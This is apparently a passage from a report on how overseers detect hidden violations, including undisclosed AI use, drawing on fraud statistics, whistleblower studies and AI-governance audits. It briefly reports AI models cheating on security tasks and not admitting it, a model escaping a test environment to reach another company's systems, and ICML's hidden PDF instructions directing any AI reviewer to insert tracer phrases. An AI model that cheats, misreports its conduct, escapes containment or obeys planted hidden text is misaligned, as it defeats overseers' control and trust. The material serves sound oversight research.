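Back-checks should also work well for documents, perhaps better than for pollution. A delivered report stays the same for both reviewers, while a factory can run its filters just for the day of a visit. At present, the consultant often chooses and pays the report's reviewer, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The client could instead choose the first reviewer at random, pay that reviewer directly, and have another specialist repeat one check in five. The two reviewers would have to work independently, so they could not rely on the same AI model.

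For hidden AI use, the AI tool's provider is like the employer in the tax example, since it can record who used the tool and when. But providers don't normally report this to courts or clients. A company can inspect the accounts it gives its staff, but workers' personal accounts are harder to check, like cash income. Drafts and editing histories can help, although they are weaker evidence because the author may control them. Logs of data transfers may not cover a worker's own phone.

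Employees may respond to monitoring of company accounts by switching to personal ones, just as the officials may have hired relatives when they could steal less. The company's logs would show fewer violations whether employees had stopped committing them or had only moved them to personal accounts. To find out which, an organization could introduce the monitoring in randomly chosen departments and anonymously survey staff in all departments about their use of personal accounts. The answers would be less reliable than core samples, but they would cover conduct that the logs miss.

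### Audits of AI use in New York

Recent audits in New York show the effects of overseeing AI use without an independent record. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

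The state auditors did something close to a back-check of the department's work. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the state auditors found 17 potential ones. If all 17 were real violations, the department had recognized only about 6% of them. That figure is rough, because the sample is small and some of the potential cases may turn out to be lawful. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints.

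According to a Comptroller's notice republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post their bias audits. Job applicants often didn't know that an AI tool was screening them, so they had little reason to complain. An employer that broke the law by staying silent therefore also removed much of the evidence of the violation. More frequent reviews of company websites would do little to solve this problem.

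The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. A later state audit found that the city relies on them to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. But that number could rise because agencies use more tools or report more of them, and the city can't tell from it how many they left out. The city could compare the agencies' lists with its payments to software companies, which would require little knowledge of AI. This might expose unreported tools that an agency bought, but not a free chatbot that an employee opened in a browser.

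## What fraud records show about who finds violations

Few organizations could repeat the experiments in Indonesia or Gujarat, but many keep records of the frauds they have found and how they found them. These records are relevant to AI-related violations because people who commit fraud usually try to hide it. By themselves, the records show what share of the detected frauds each method found, but not what share of all frauds it found.

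### How frauds against employers come to light

The 2026 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) covers occupational fraud, which people commit against the organization they work for, such as by billing it for fictitious purchases. The ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

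| How the fraud first came to light | Detection share | Median duration in months | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 | $93,000 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 | $133,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 | $163,000 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 | $135,000 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 | $138,000 |
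| External audit | 2% | 18 | $334,000 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 | $66,000 |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 | $500,000 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 | $125,000 |

Other channels account for the remaining 5%. The losses come from a statistical table that covers only 1,044 of the cases. A chart in the same report gives different medians for most channels, but in both, frauds revealed by law enforcement had the largest median loss and those revealed by surveillance had the smallest.

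Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 24% of all frauds, more than internal audit or management review did. Customers and vendors know little about what happens inside a company, but a customer can notice that a payment never reached the account, and a vendor can notice a demand for a bribe.

External auditors were the first to find only 2% of the frauds, although 83% of the organizations had their financial statements audited. The audits can still be useful, because their main purpose is to check whether the accounts are accurate, and many thefts are too small to affect that. Audits may also deter frauds, which then never appear in any record. The guaranteed audits in Indonesia, for example, reduced theft without leading to prosecutions.

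ACFE concludes that organizations can uncover fraud up to four times faster by actively looking for it, since frauds found by surveillance had lasted six months and those found by law enforcement had lasted 24. But different channels may catch different frauds. A camera can record a warehouse worker stealing stock, but not an executive approving false invoices. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and cost $50,000, compared with 23 months and $475,000 for owners and executives. If surveillance mostly catches ordinary employees, the frauds it finds would be shorter and less costly even if it found the same fraud no faster than other methods.

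The way examiners chose their cases also limits what an overseer can learn from the shares. Each examiner described a single large case, and only if the investigation was complete and had identified a culprit with reasonable certainty. The survey therefore leaves out thieves whom managers dismissed without calling an investigator. It may also overrepresent cases found through tips, because a tip often names a suspect, while an auditor who finds money missing may never learn who took it.

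Tips also uncovered 43% of the cases in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), and employees sent 52% of those tips. Because the two surveys agree, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but both rely on cases that examiners chose, so they could share the same bias. The share of cases uncovered by tips varies by region, from 36% in the United States and Canada to 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean.

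### Who first exposes corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues examined a different kind of fraud, in which companies mislead their investors. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. To remove weak claims, they dropped cases that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. A few other exclusions left 216 cases. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

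The researchers wanted to know who had started the chain of events that exposed each fraud:

1. They read about 800 news articles per case.
2. A law student and at least one of the researchers independently identified the first detector. A year later, the researchers coded the cases again without looking at the earlier decisions.
3. They credited journalists only if the article didn't attribute the discovery to anyone else.
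4. They credited short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, if bets against the company had been unusually high in the preceding three months. This raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from five to 22.
5. As a check, they confirmed that share prices fell sharply around the dates they had chosen, by about 20% on average.

Someone other than the famous whistleblower sometimes detects a fraud first. The researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with first detecting the fraud at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, although many people think of the employee Sherron Watkins as the whistleblower.

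In 64 cases, the company exposed the fraud itself, often after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| First outside detector or employee | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
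| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and other media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% | 8% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a formal duty to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Employees may have helped expose more, because the researchers couldn't rule out that some had secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst.

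No single group accounts for as large a share of detections as tips do in the survey of fraud examiners. One reason is that the survey groups tips together, whether they come from an employee, a customer or a competitor. Another is that large listed companies attract journalists and investors who have something to gain from exposing them. The media's share nearly doubles when frauds are weighted by size, which suggests that journalists concentrate on big stories. They are unlikely to take much interest in an unchecked report at a small firm.

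### Learning of a violation as a by-product

People close to the work often learn about a fraud without looking for it. An employee responsible for safety may discover that management is misleading investors about safety standards. An industry regulator may come across a financial fraud while inspecting a drug company for other reasons. By contrast, lawyers and short sellers have to search many honest companies to find a dishonest one, and they pay for the search whether or not they find anything.

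Employees also tend to know what normal work looks like. The person who runs a company's warehouse knows immediately that it can't have shipped as many products as it claims, which an outsider may need weeks to learn. People close to the work therefore need less searching to find a violation and are more likely to have the expertise to recognize it.

Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing ten types of potential detector for each fraud. The types without direct access to inside information were 15 percentage points less likely to expose it. When the analysis weighted larger frauds more heavily, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, perhaps because a large fraud can justify an expensive search. The test is not fully independent, because the researchers decided which groups had access partly from how detectors in these same cases got their information.

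Access to inside information isn't enough on its own. Auditors have it too, but they depend on what the company shows them, and half of those who exposed a fraud soon lost the client. After the Enron scandal, new rules gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of outside detections rose from 6% to 24%. Appointed checkers may find considerably more when they have a stronger reason to look. But several reforms happened at about the same time, so it is unclear which of them mattered, and the data end in 2004, so it is also unclear whether the improvement lasted.

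### Rewards for tips

An employee who knows about a fraud must still decide whether to report it, often at the risk of retaliation. Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that depend heavily on government payments, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. In three cases that had settled, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

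The researchers tested three other explanations for the difference:

- Rewards might encourage weak accusations. But the fraction of lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for small amounts was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.
- Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger moral duty to speak up. But employees in regulated industries as a whole were not significantly more likely to expose fraud.
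- Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Employees did expose more frauds in such companies, but taking this into account didn't remove the healthcare effect.

Rewards remain the most plausible explanation, but the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, so the true share could be anywhere from a little over 20% to a little over 60%.

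A higher share also doesn't prove that rewards increase the number of frauds found. Suppose that without rewards, employees expose 14 of every 100 detected frauds and others expose 86. If rewards lead employees to expose 60 while others still expose 86, the employees' share rises to 41% and the total rises to 146. But their share would also rise to 41% if they exposed 27 more frauds that others would have found anyway, and the total would stay at 100. Rewards might still be worthwhile then, since employees may report the frauds earlier.

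The survey of fraud examiners provides weaker evidence for rewards. Only 14% of the organizations offered them, and their median loss was $100,000, compared with $108,000 for the rest. This was the smallest difference among the 18 anti-fraud measures ACFE compared. Company rewards are probably far smaller than those in the healthcare cases, which could explain the weak result. The comparison also leaves out undetected frauds, so it would miss the main benefit of rewards if they expose frauds that would otherwise stay hidden.

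Organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report had a median loss of $100,000 and found frauds after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The two groups may also differ in other ways. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that only 24% of firms with fewer than 100 employees have a hotline, and small firms tend to have fewer other controls too.

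The same article cites the fact that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud training as evidence that training makes hotlines more effective. But 67% of the organizations trained their employees, so we would expect a figure close to 71% even if training had no effect on who reports. The figure is therefore only weak evidence of such an effect.

### Estimating how much fraud nobody finds

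None of these records include undetected frauds, but probability theory offers a way to estimate how many there are. Let F mean that a company commits fraud. Then:

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) ÷ Pr(caught | F)

Researchers can count the companies that commit fraud and get caught. Dividing the fraction of companies caught by the detection rate gives the fraction that commit fraud. If 3% of companies are caught committing fraud and the detection rate is one in three, 9% of companies commit fraud.

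"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?", a later paper by the same team as the study of 216 frauds, uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate what share of frauds are detected. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, and it had audited Enron and about a fifth of large listed US companies. After the scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for frauds like Enron's. The collapse was a natural experiment because it exposed Andersen's former clients to much more scrutiny than other companies, for reasons outside the researchers' control.

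The estimate works as follows:

1. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies.
2. They counted the frauds that had begun before November 30, 2001, and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The collapse was unexpected, so it couldn't have deterred these frauds.
3. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups.
4. They also assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.
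5. Under these assumptions, the normal detection rate is the fraction of other companies with an exposed fraud, divided by the same fraction for former Andersen clients.

For example, if fraud was exposed at 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

The estimated detection rate depended on the measure of fraud. It was 0.29 for securities frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to published accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities frauds in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. The researchers' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They based it on the first two measures because new auditors are most likely to find such problems.

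In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33, the best estimate of the detection rate, suggests that about 10% were committing one. Using the detection rate for securities frauds alone, 0.47, gives about 7%. The choice of rate matters because 168 of the 189 events behind the best estimate were corrections to accounts, which don't always involve an intention to deceive.

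The researchers describe 0.33 as an upper bound on the detection rate because even intense scrutiny probably missed some frauds. If that scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. The other companies probably also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would make the normal detection rate look higher than it was.

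But 0.33 is an upper bound only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Without the two assumptions, the calculation becomes:

normal detection rate = observed ratio × fraction of frauds exposed at Andersen clients × (fraud rate at Andersen clients ÷ fraud rate at other companies)

If Andersen's clients committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies and the scrutiny exposed all of it, the normal detection rate would be about 0.5. Andersen's clients would have to have committed fraud three times as often for all of the other companies' frauds to have been detected.

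Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. They compared the two groups on eight measures between 1998 and 2000, and Andersen's clients didn't look more fraudulent on any of them. There are still reasons to suspect some difference. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before Enron, and another study found more earnings manipulation among clients of its Houston office than among its rivals' clients there.

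Four of these measures count only frauds that came to light, so they can't settle the question. A lenient auditor might have more fraudulent clients but expose fewer of their frauds, leaving the count unchanged. The other four are more useful because they come from statistical models that flag suspicious patterns in a company's accounts, whether or not anyone has discovered a fraud. However, these models can miss frauds that leave no such pattern.

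From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the groups had similar rates of exposed fraud. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, they would probably have kept getting caught more often. The similarity also suggests that the scrutiny had uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, fewer should have been left to find later. Leaving out particular industries and regions made little difference to the estimate.

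Andersen's clients could still have been somewhat more fraudulent, but a threefold difference seems unlikely. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that much corporate fraud stays hidden than for the exact figure of two-thirds.

Another survey gives weak support for this claim. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies* (2025), employees estimated that a typical company loses 3% of its revenue to fraud, but reported known losses of just over 1%. Board and audit committee members estimated 2%, and outsiders such as auditors, consultants and regulators estimated 4%. Some of the gap between estimated and known losses may reflect undetected fraud, but respondents may also believe that other companies have more fraud than their own.

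Employees exposed more of the 216 frauds in the study than any other group, but their total was only 26, or 12%. At a detection rate of 0.33, this implies that employees exposed about 4% of all such frauds, auditors about 2.4%, and the SEC about 1.5%. These estimates are rough because the detection rate comes from a partly different set of frauds and companies, and from large listed companies with many people watching them. The estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 0.29 among smaller listed companies, compared with 0.47 among large ones.

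### When only one person knows

Dyck and colleagues assume that few, if any, corporate frauds can happen without several employees knowing. The assumption is reasonable for false accounts, which usually require people to prepare documents, enter figures and approve the results. It is less convincing when a worker privately pastes a client's file into a chatbot, because the worker doesn't need an accomplice and the client still has the file, so nothing appears to be missing.

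If five employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A private use of AI might be visible to only one colleague. If that colleague has a 10% chance of noticing it and a 10% chance of reporting it if they do, the chance of a tip is 1%.

Repeated violations are more likely to be discovered. If each of 50 occasions carries an independent 1% chance of a tip, the chance of at least one tip is about 39%. But someone who works alone at home may never have a witness, however often they use the tool. Tips are therefore more likely to reveal a habit in a shared office than a single leak, although a single leak can do serious damage.

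The survey by Gillespie and colleagues suggests that misuse of AI often has witnesses. But an employee who knows about one colleague's misuse may not know about misuse by ten others. The detection rate depends on the fraction of violations that have a witness, which the survey didn't measure. An employer could estimate this fraction with an anonymous survey that asks employees about their own undisclosed use of AI and whether any colleague knew about it.

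The by-product argument works better for unverified AI output, because other people may have to use the work. An engineer who builds something from a faulty calculation, or a lawyer who looks up an invented case, can discover the error without trying to audit anyone. But they may discover it too late to prevent harm, and using the work doesn't reveal skipped checks that caused no error or hidden AI use in sound work.

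Rewards would also be harder to design. A contractor who bills the government for inspections that nobody did might have to return the money, and the colleague who reported the fraud could receive part of it. But when an employee secretly uses a chatbot to write a good internal memo, there is usually no money to recover, so the employer would have to fund the reward itself. It might then receive many false reports about people whose writing merely sounds like a chatbot's, with no easy way to tell them from the true ones.

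## Whistleblowing by insiders

An overseer can tell true accusations from false ones more easily when the insider offers more than a suspicion. Suppose a junior consultant tells a client that nobody checked the figures in chapter four of a report, which the client could not have learned from the chapter itself. The consultant also explains that the projected savings depend on those figures, and hands over a message in which the project manager wrote that there was no time to check them. A client who can't follow the calculations can still read the message and ask the manager about it.

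Insiders, people who work or used to work for the organization, can therefore tell overseers what happened, explain why it matters, and provide documents that others can check. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes whistleblowers who did this. One alerted staff to a possible ongoing investment fraud, which led them to open an investigation. Another helped staff in an existing investigation understand complicated transactions among numerous entities, and identified key witnesses and documents. Even expert overseers, such as the SEC's specialists in financial fraud, sometimes need an insider to explain what they are looking at.

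A non-expert overseer should be most careful with the insider's explanation. An insider can sincerely misunderstand a calculation, and the overseer is no better able to judge the insider's reasoning than the original work. Documents reduce this problem because the overseer can show them to someone else.

### Specific breaches and public warnings

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal discusses Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Wylie revealed that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target people with political advertising. The profiles stayed on Facebook, so users had no missing data to notice. Wylie risked being sued for breaking nondisclosure agreements. Several federal inquiries followed his disclosure. He claimed that the harvest was his idea, which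 helps explain how he knew so much about it.

Another report concerned OpenAI, which until 2024 required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since dropped the policy, according to The Information. A regulator can read such a contract without understanding AI.

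An insider's public warning of catastrophe is expert testimony about a disputed question. An overseer can't confirm it by checking a file, and has to weigh it with the methods Goldman describes for choosing between experts. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI researcher resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about existential risk that went viral. A member of OpenAI's safety staff also resigned publicly in October. Such warnings may be correct, and they can influence policy. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development soon after the September resignation, although the timing doesn't prove that the resignation prompted him.

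People often count whistleblower accounts that describe a particular breach together with those that don't. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cites "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards but does not identify the accounts. A count of the violations insiders reveal should include only accounts that describe a particular breach.

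### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what happens to people who report. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on a case, mostly reading interviews and news reports. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the lower figure and as a "yes" for the upper.

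| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| Made the first report to someone outside the organization | 50% |
| Made the last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
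| Had feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

Half of the whistleblowers first told somebody inside the organization, and most eventually reported outside it. Beri and Baker cite an earlier study that found the same shift to outside reporting without relying on famous cases, so the pattern is probably real. A board that first hears about a violation from a journalist should therefore ask whether an employee had already reported it internally.

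At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. But ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. Much of that time may therefore pass before a future whistleblower discovers the wrongdoing, or after the first report fails to stop it.

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. An overseer who refuses to deal with participants could lose some of the best-informed witnesses. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced four awards because the whistleblowers had joined in the misconduct or profited from it, but it still granted the awards.

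The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and became well known. It can't show what fraction of witnesses speak up, or what fraction of reports have any effect. Employees who were too frightened to report don't appear, so the table probably understates how often fear keeps people quiet.

The retaliation figure could also be too high because a whistleblower who loses a job makes a better news story. If employers retaliated in 40% of all successful cases, and retaliation doubled the chance that a case became famous, retaliation would appear in 57% of the famous ones. The small sample adds uncertainty, since 17 cases out of 30 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%, even among the whistleblowers on the lists.

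Fame probably distorts the anonymity figure most, since a whistleblower whom nobody can name is unlikely to end up on a list. It may also affect the share of insiders. Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure of 62%, well below the 90% in their sample. Most whistleblowers are insiders by either figure.

### Sorting true tips from false ones

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same pair had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds totaled a record 53,753, nearly 19% more than the previous year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

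The SEC's report doesn't state how many tips its staff acted on, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports 456 enforcement actions that year, and Orrick mentions another 1,095 matters that the SEC investigated and closed without action. If each of these 1,551 matters had begun with a different tip, they would account for about 3% of the year's tips. The true fraction could be lower, because investigations also begin in other ways, or higher, if several tips concerned the same matter or staff looked into many tips without opening an investigation.

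Awards are a worse guide to how useful tips are. The SEC rewarded 48 people in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for every 500 whistleblower tips. But it pays only when a case leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, so a useful tip about a smaller fraud earns nothing. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the number of awards rose to 65 in fiscal 2026, while the SEC (2026) counted only 348 enforcement actions that year. The rise in awards does not show that tips had become more useful.

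Beri and Baker cite critics who say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips. At 27,000 tips a year, each person would have to review two to four every working day. That pace may leave enough time to notice a detailed, well-documented tip, but not to work out whether a complicated transaction was legal.

An office without technical staff can't judge the substance of a report about AI, even with plenty of time, but it can ask for evidence that anybody could check, such as a dated message, the location of a file or the name of a second witness. Suppose the office receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true, and that 70% of the people with true tips can provide such evidence, compared with 10% of the others. The office is left with 35 true tips and 95 false ones. That makes 130 cases to investigate instead of 1,000, with about one in four true instead of one in 20, and they are few enough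 to show to an outside expert.

In this example, the filter also screens out 15 true tips. These would tend to come from witnesses who saw something but have no access to the records, such as an employee who noticed a colleague photographing a client's file with a private phone. The filter is also weak against honest mistakes, since an insider may misread real documents. A malicious insider could forge a message, so investigators should compare it with the company's own copy.

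The whistleblower's motive is less useful for sorting reports. At least a third of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to hold a grudge and at least 87% seemed to have moral reasons, so at least a fifth seemed to have both. A grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a report. But the sample contains no false reports, so it can't show whether grudges are more common among people who make them.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties, because wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. Ignoring true tips is also harmful, because many potential whistleblowers already doubt that anyone will act. Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed office with an advice service that helps people decide whether they have reasonable grounds to report. The service could catch some mistaken tips before they reach investigators, but its advisers would need the technical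 knowledge that the office lacks.

### Protection for staff at AI companies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bars companies that develop the most advanced AI models from using contracts or internal rules to silence a "covered employee". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the term means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing certain serious safety risks. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The summaries could help directors who can't judge the technical work, although the company's own staff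 would presumably write them.

SB 53 gives whistleblowers only narrow protection. Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers warnings only about dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify. The law would probably not protect an engineer outside the safety team who sees a colleague leak customer data.

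An older California law may be more useful for ordinary violations. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that it protects any employee who reports a breach of a law or regulation, whether to a government agency or within the company. It would cover reports of many personal data leaks, but probably not a report that a colleague hid AI use if this broke only a client's contract or an employer's policy.

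The European Union has broader rules. Its whistleblower directive requires reporting channels inside organizations and at public authorities, proper investigation of reports, and protection from retaliation (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Whistleblowing and the machine*). In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act directly to its AI Office.

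The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who reasonably believe there is a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly identical rules that also covered contractors. Congress had not acted by mid-September, when the letter to Senate leaders listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved its attention.

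Even a good law would be hard to enforce, because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company denied that her objections played any part and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk speaking up.

Companies' own policies vary widely. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies. Four received full marks for letting staff report anonymously and exchange messages with investigators, while three scored zero. Only two scored any points for a reporting channel run by an outside provider. An outside provider matters because company lawyers who receive a complaint may also have to defend the company against it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace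 whistleblowing?* described this conflict of interest at OpenAI, where the reporting channels ran through the legal team.

A whistleblowing policy is of little use if staff don't know about it. In mid-2025, five of six leading AI companies had not published theirs, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a post announcing a campaign for publication. Many of the current and former employees interviewed for the campaign did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it. The interviews are a reason for concern, but they come from campaigners and can't show how common distrust is among staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative has designed a survey that asks AI company employees about barriers to speaking up, but people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may have more complaints than their colleagues. A company would get a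 more reliable figure by letting an outside body question a random sample of its staff.

### Secrecy agreements, small teams and AI agents

Wylie spoke out despite a secrecy agreement, but nobody can count the people such agreements keep silent. Laws such as SB 53 can make these agreements unenforceable, but an employee who doesn't know this will still obey them. The yearly written notice of rights that SB 53 requires may therefore matter as much as making the agreements unenforceable.

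Anonymity is harder to protect in small teams, because the content of a report can reveal who sent it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that every employee make a visit of the same length to a secure building run by an independent verifier, so that the employer can't tell who used the visit to report something. This would be impractical at a company with 100,000 employees. The verifier could invite only the most relevant employees, but the company might lie about which ones those are.

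Equal visits hide who reported a violation only if several people knew about it. If five people saw a consultant skip a check, the employer can only guess which of them reported it, but a sole witness has no anonymity. Most of the 30 cases came from organizations with more than 10,000 employees, so they may not be a good guide to what happens in a team of four.

When AI agents do the work, there may be nobody left to report a violation except the person who committed it. Analysts who prepare a report together may each notice that the others did no checking, but if an agent prepares it and one consultant sends it to the client, the consultant who broke the rule may be the only person who knows that nobody checked it. Engineers who read the agent's logs could become a new kind of insider, but only if somebody keeps the logs and gives them a reason to look.

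### Reports by AI systems

Some researchers have therefore proposed that AI systems should report violations themselves. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a system report on the company that made or deployed it, but only through authorized channels. A report would normally go to the company's compliance staff, but could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the case was urgent or the company failed to act. Investigators would screen the evidence before treating the report as justified. In one of their examples, the software that asks website visitors for permission to collect data could raise an alert whenever a site collected the data of someone who had refused, which requires only comparing two records.

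Most violations are harder to identify. If they are rare among an agent's many tasks, even a low error rate could make most of its reports false, as with the detector of hidden AI use. A system that can send reports outside the company is also a security risk, because an attacker might trick it into sending confidential files. If the agent contacts a regulator or journalist on its own initiative and is wrong, it has leaked confidential data, and it is unclear who would be liable.

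Alerts to a person inside the organization avoid some of these dangers, but they are closer to ordinary monitoring than to whistleblowing. An agent may also be unreliable in reporting its own misconduct. The models that AISI caught cheating on security tasks did not reliably admit it when researchers asked.

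## How planted markers and text detectors find hidden AI use

Someone who secretly uses AI at home may have no colleague to report it, and the finished text may show no sign of it. An overseer who supplies the material for the work can hide a signal in it that turns up in the work if somebody gives the material to an AI tool. Otherwise, the overseer can run the finished text through software that estimates whether AI wrote it. Machine learning conferences tried both methods on a large scale in 2025 and 2026. The conferences rely on peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers, and many restrict AI because they want a person's judgment.

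### Hidden instructions at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received more than 24,000 papers in 2026. Its reviewers worked under one of two policies, which ICML published in advance. The conservative policy banned AI, apart from incidental use in tools such as spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Reviewers who strongly preferred the permissive policy did not have to follow the ban. ICML warned that violators could lose their own submissions.

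The organizers explained how they enforced the ban in a post by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction that a person would not see, telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched each submitted review for the two phrases belonging to that paper.
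4. A person read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

This revealed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the organizers rejected the 497 papers connected with them. They also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Some reviewers later wrote to the organizers to admit the violation.

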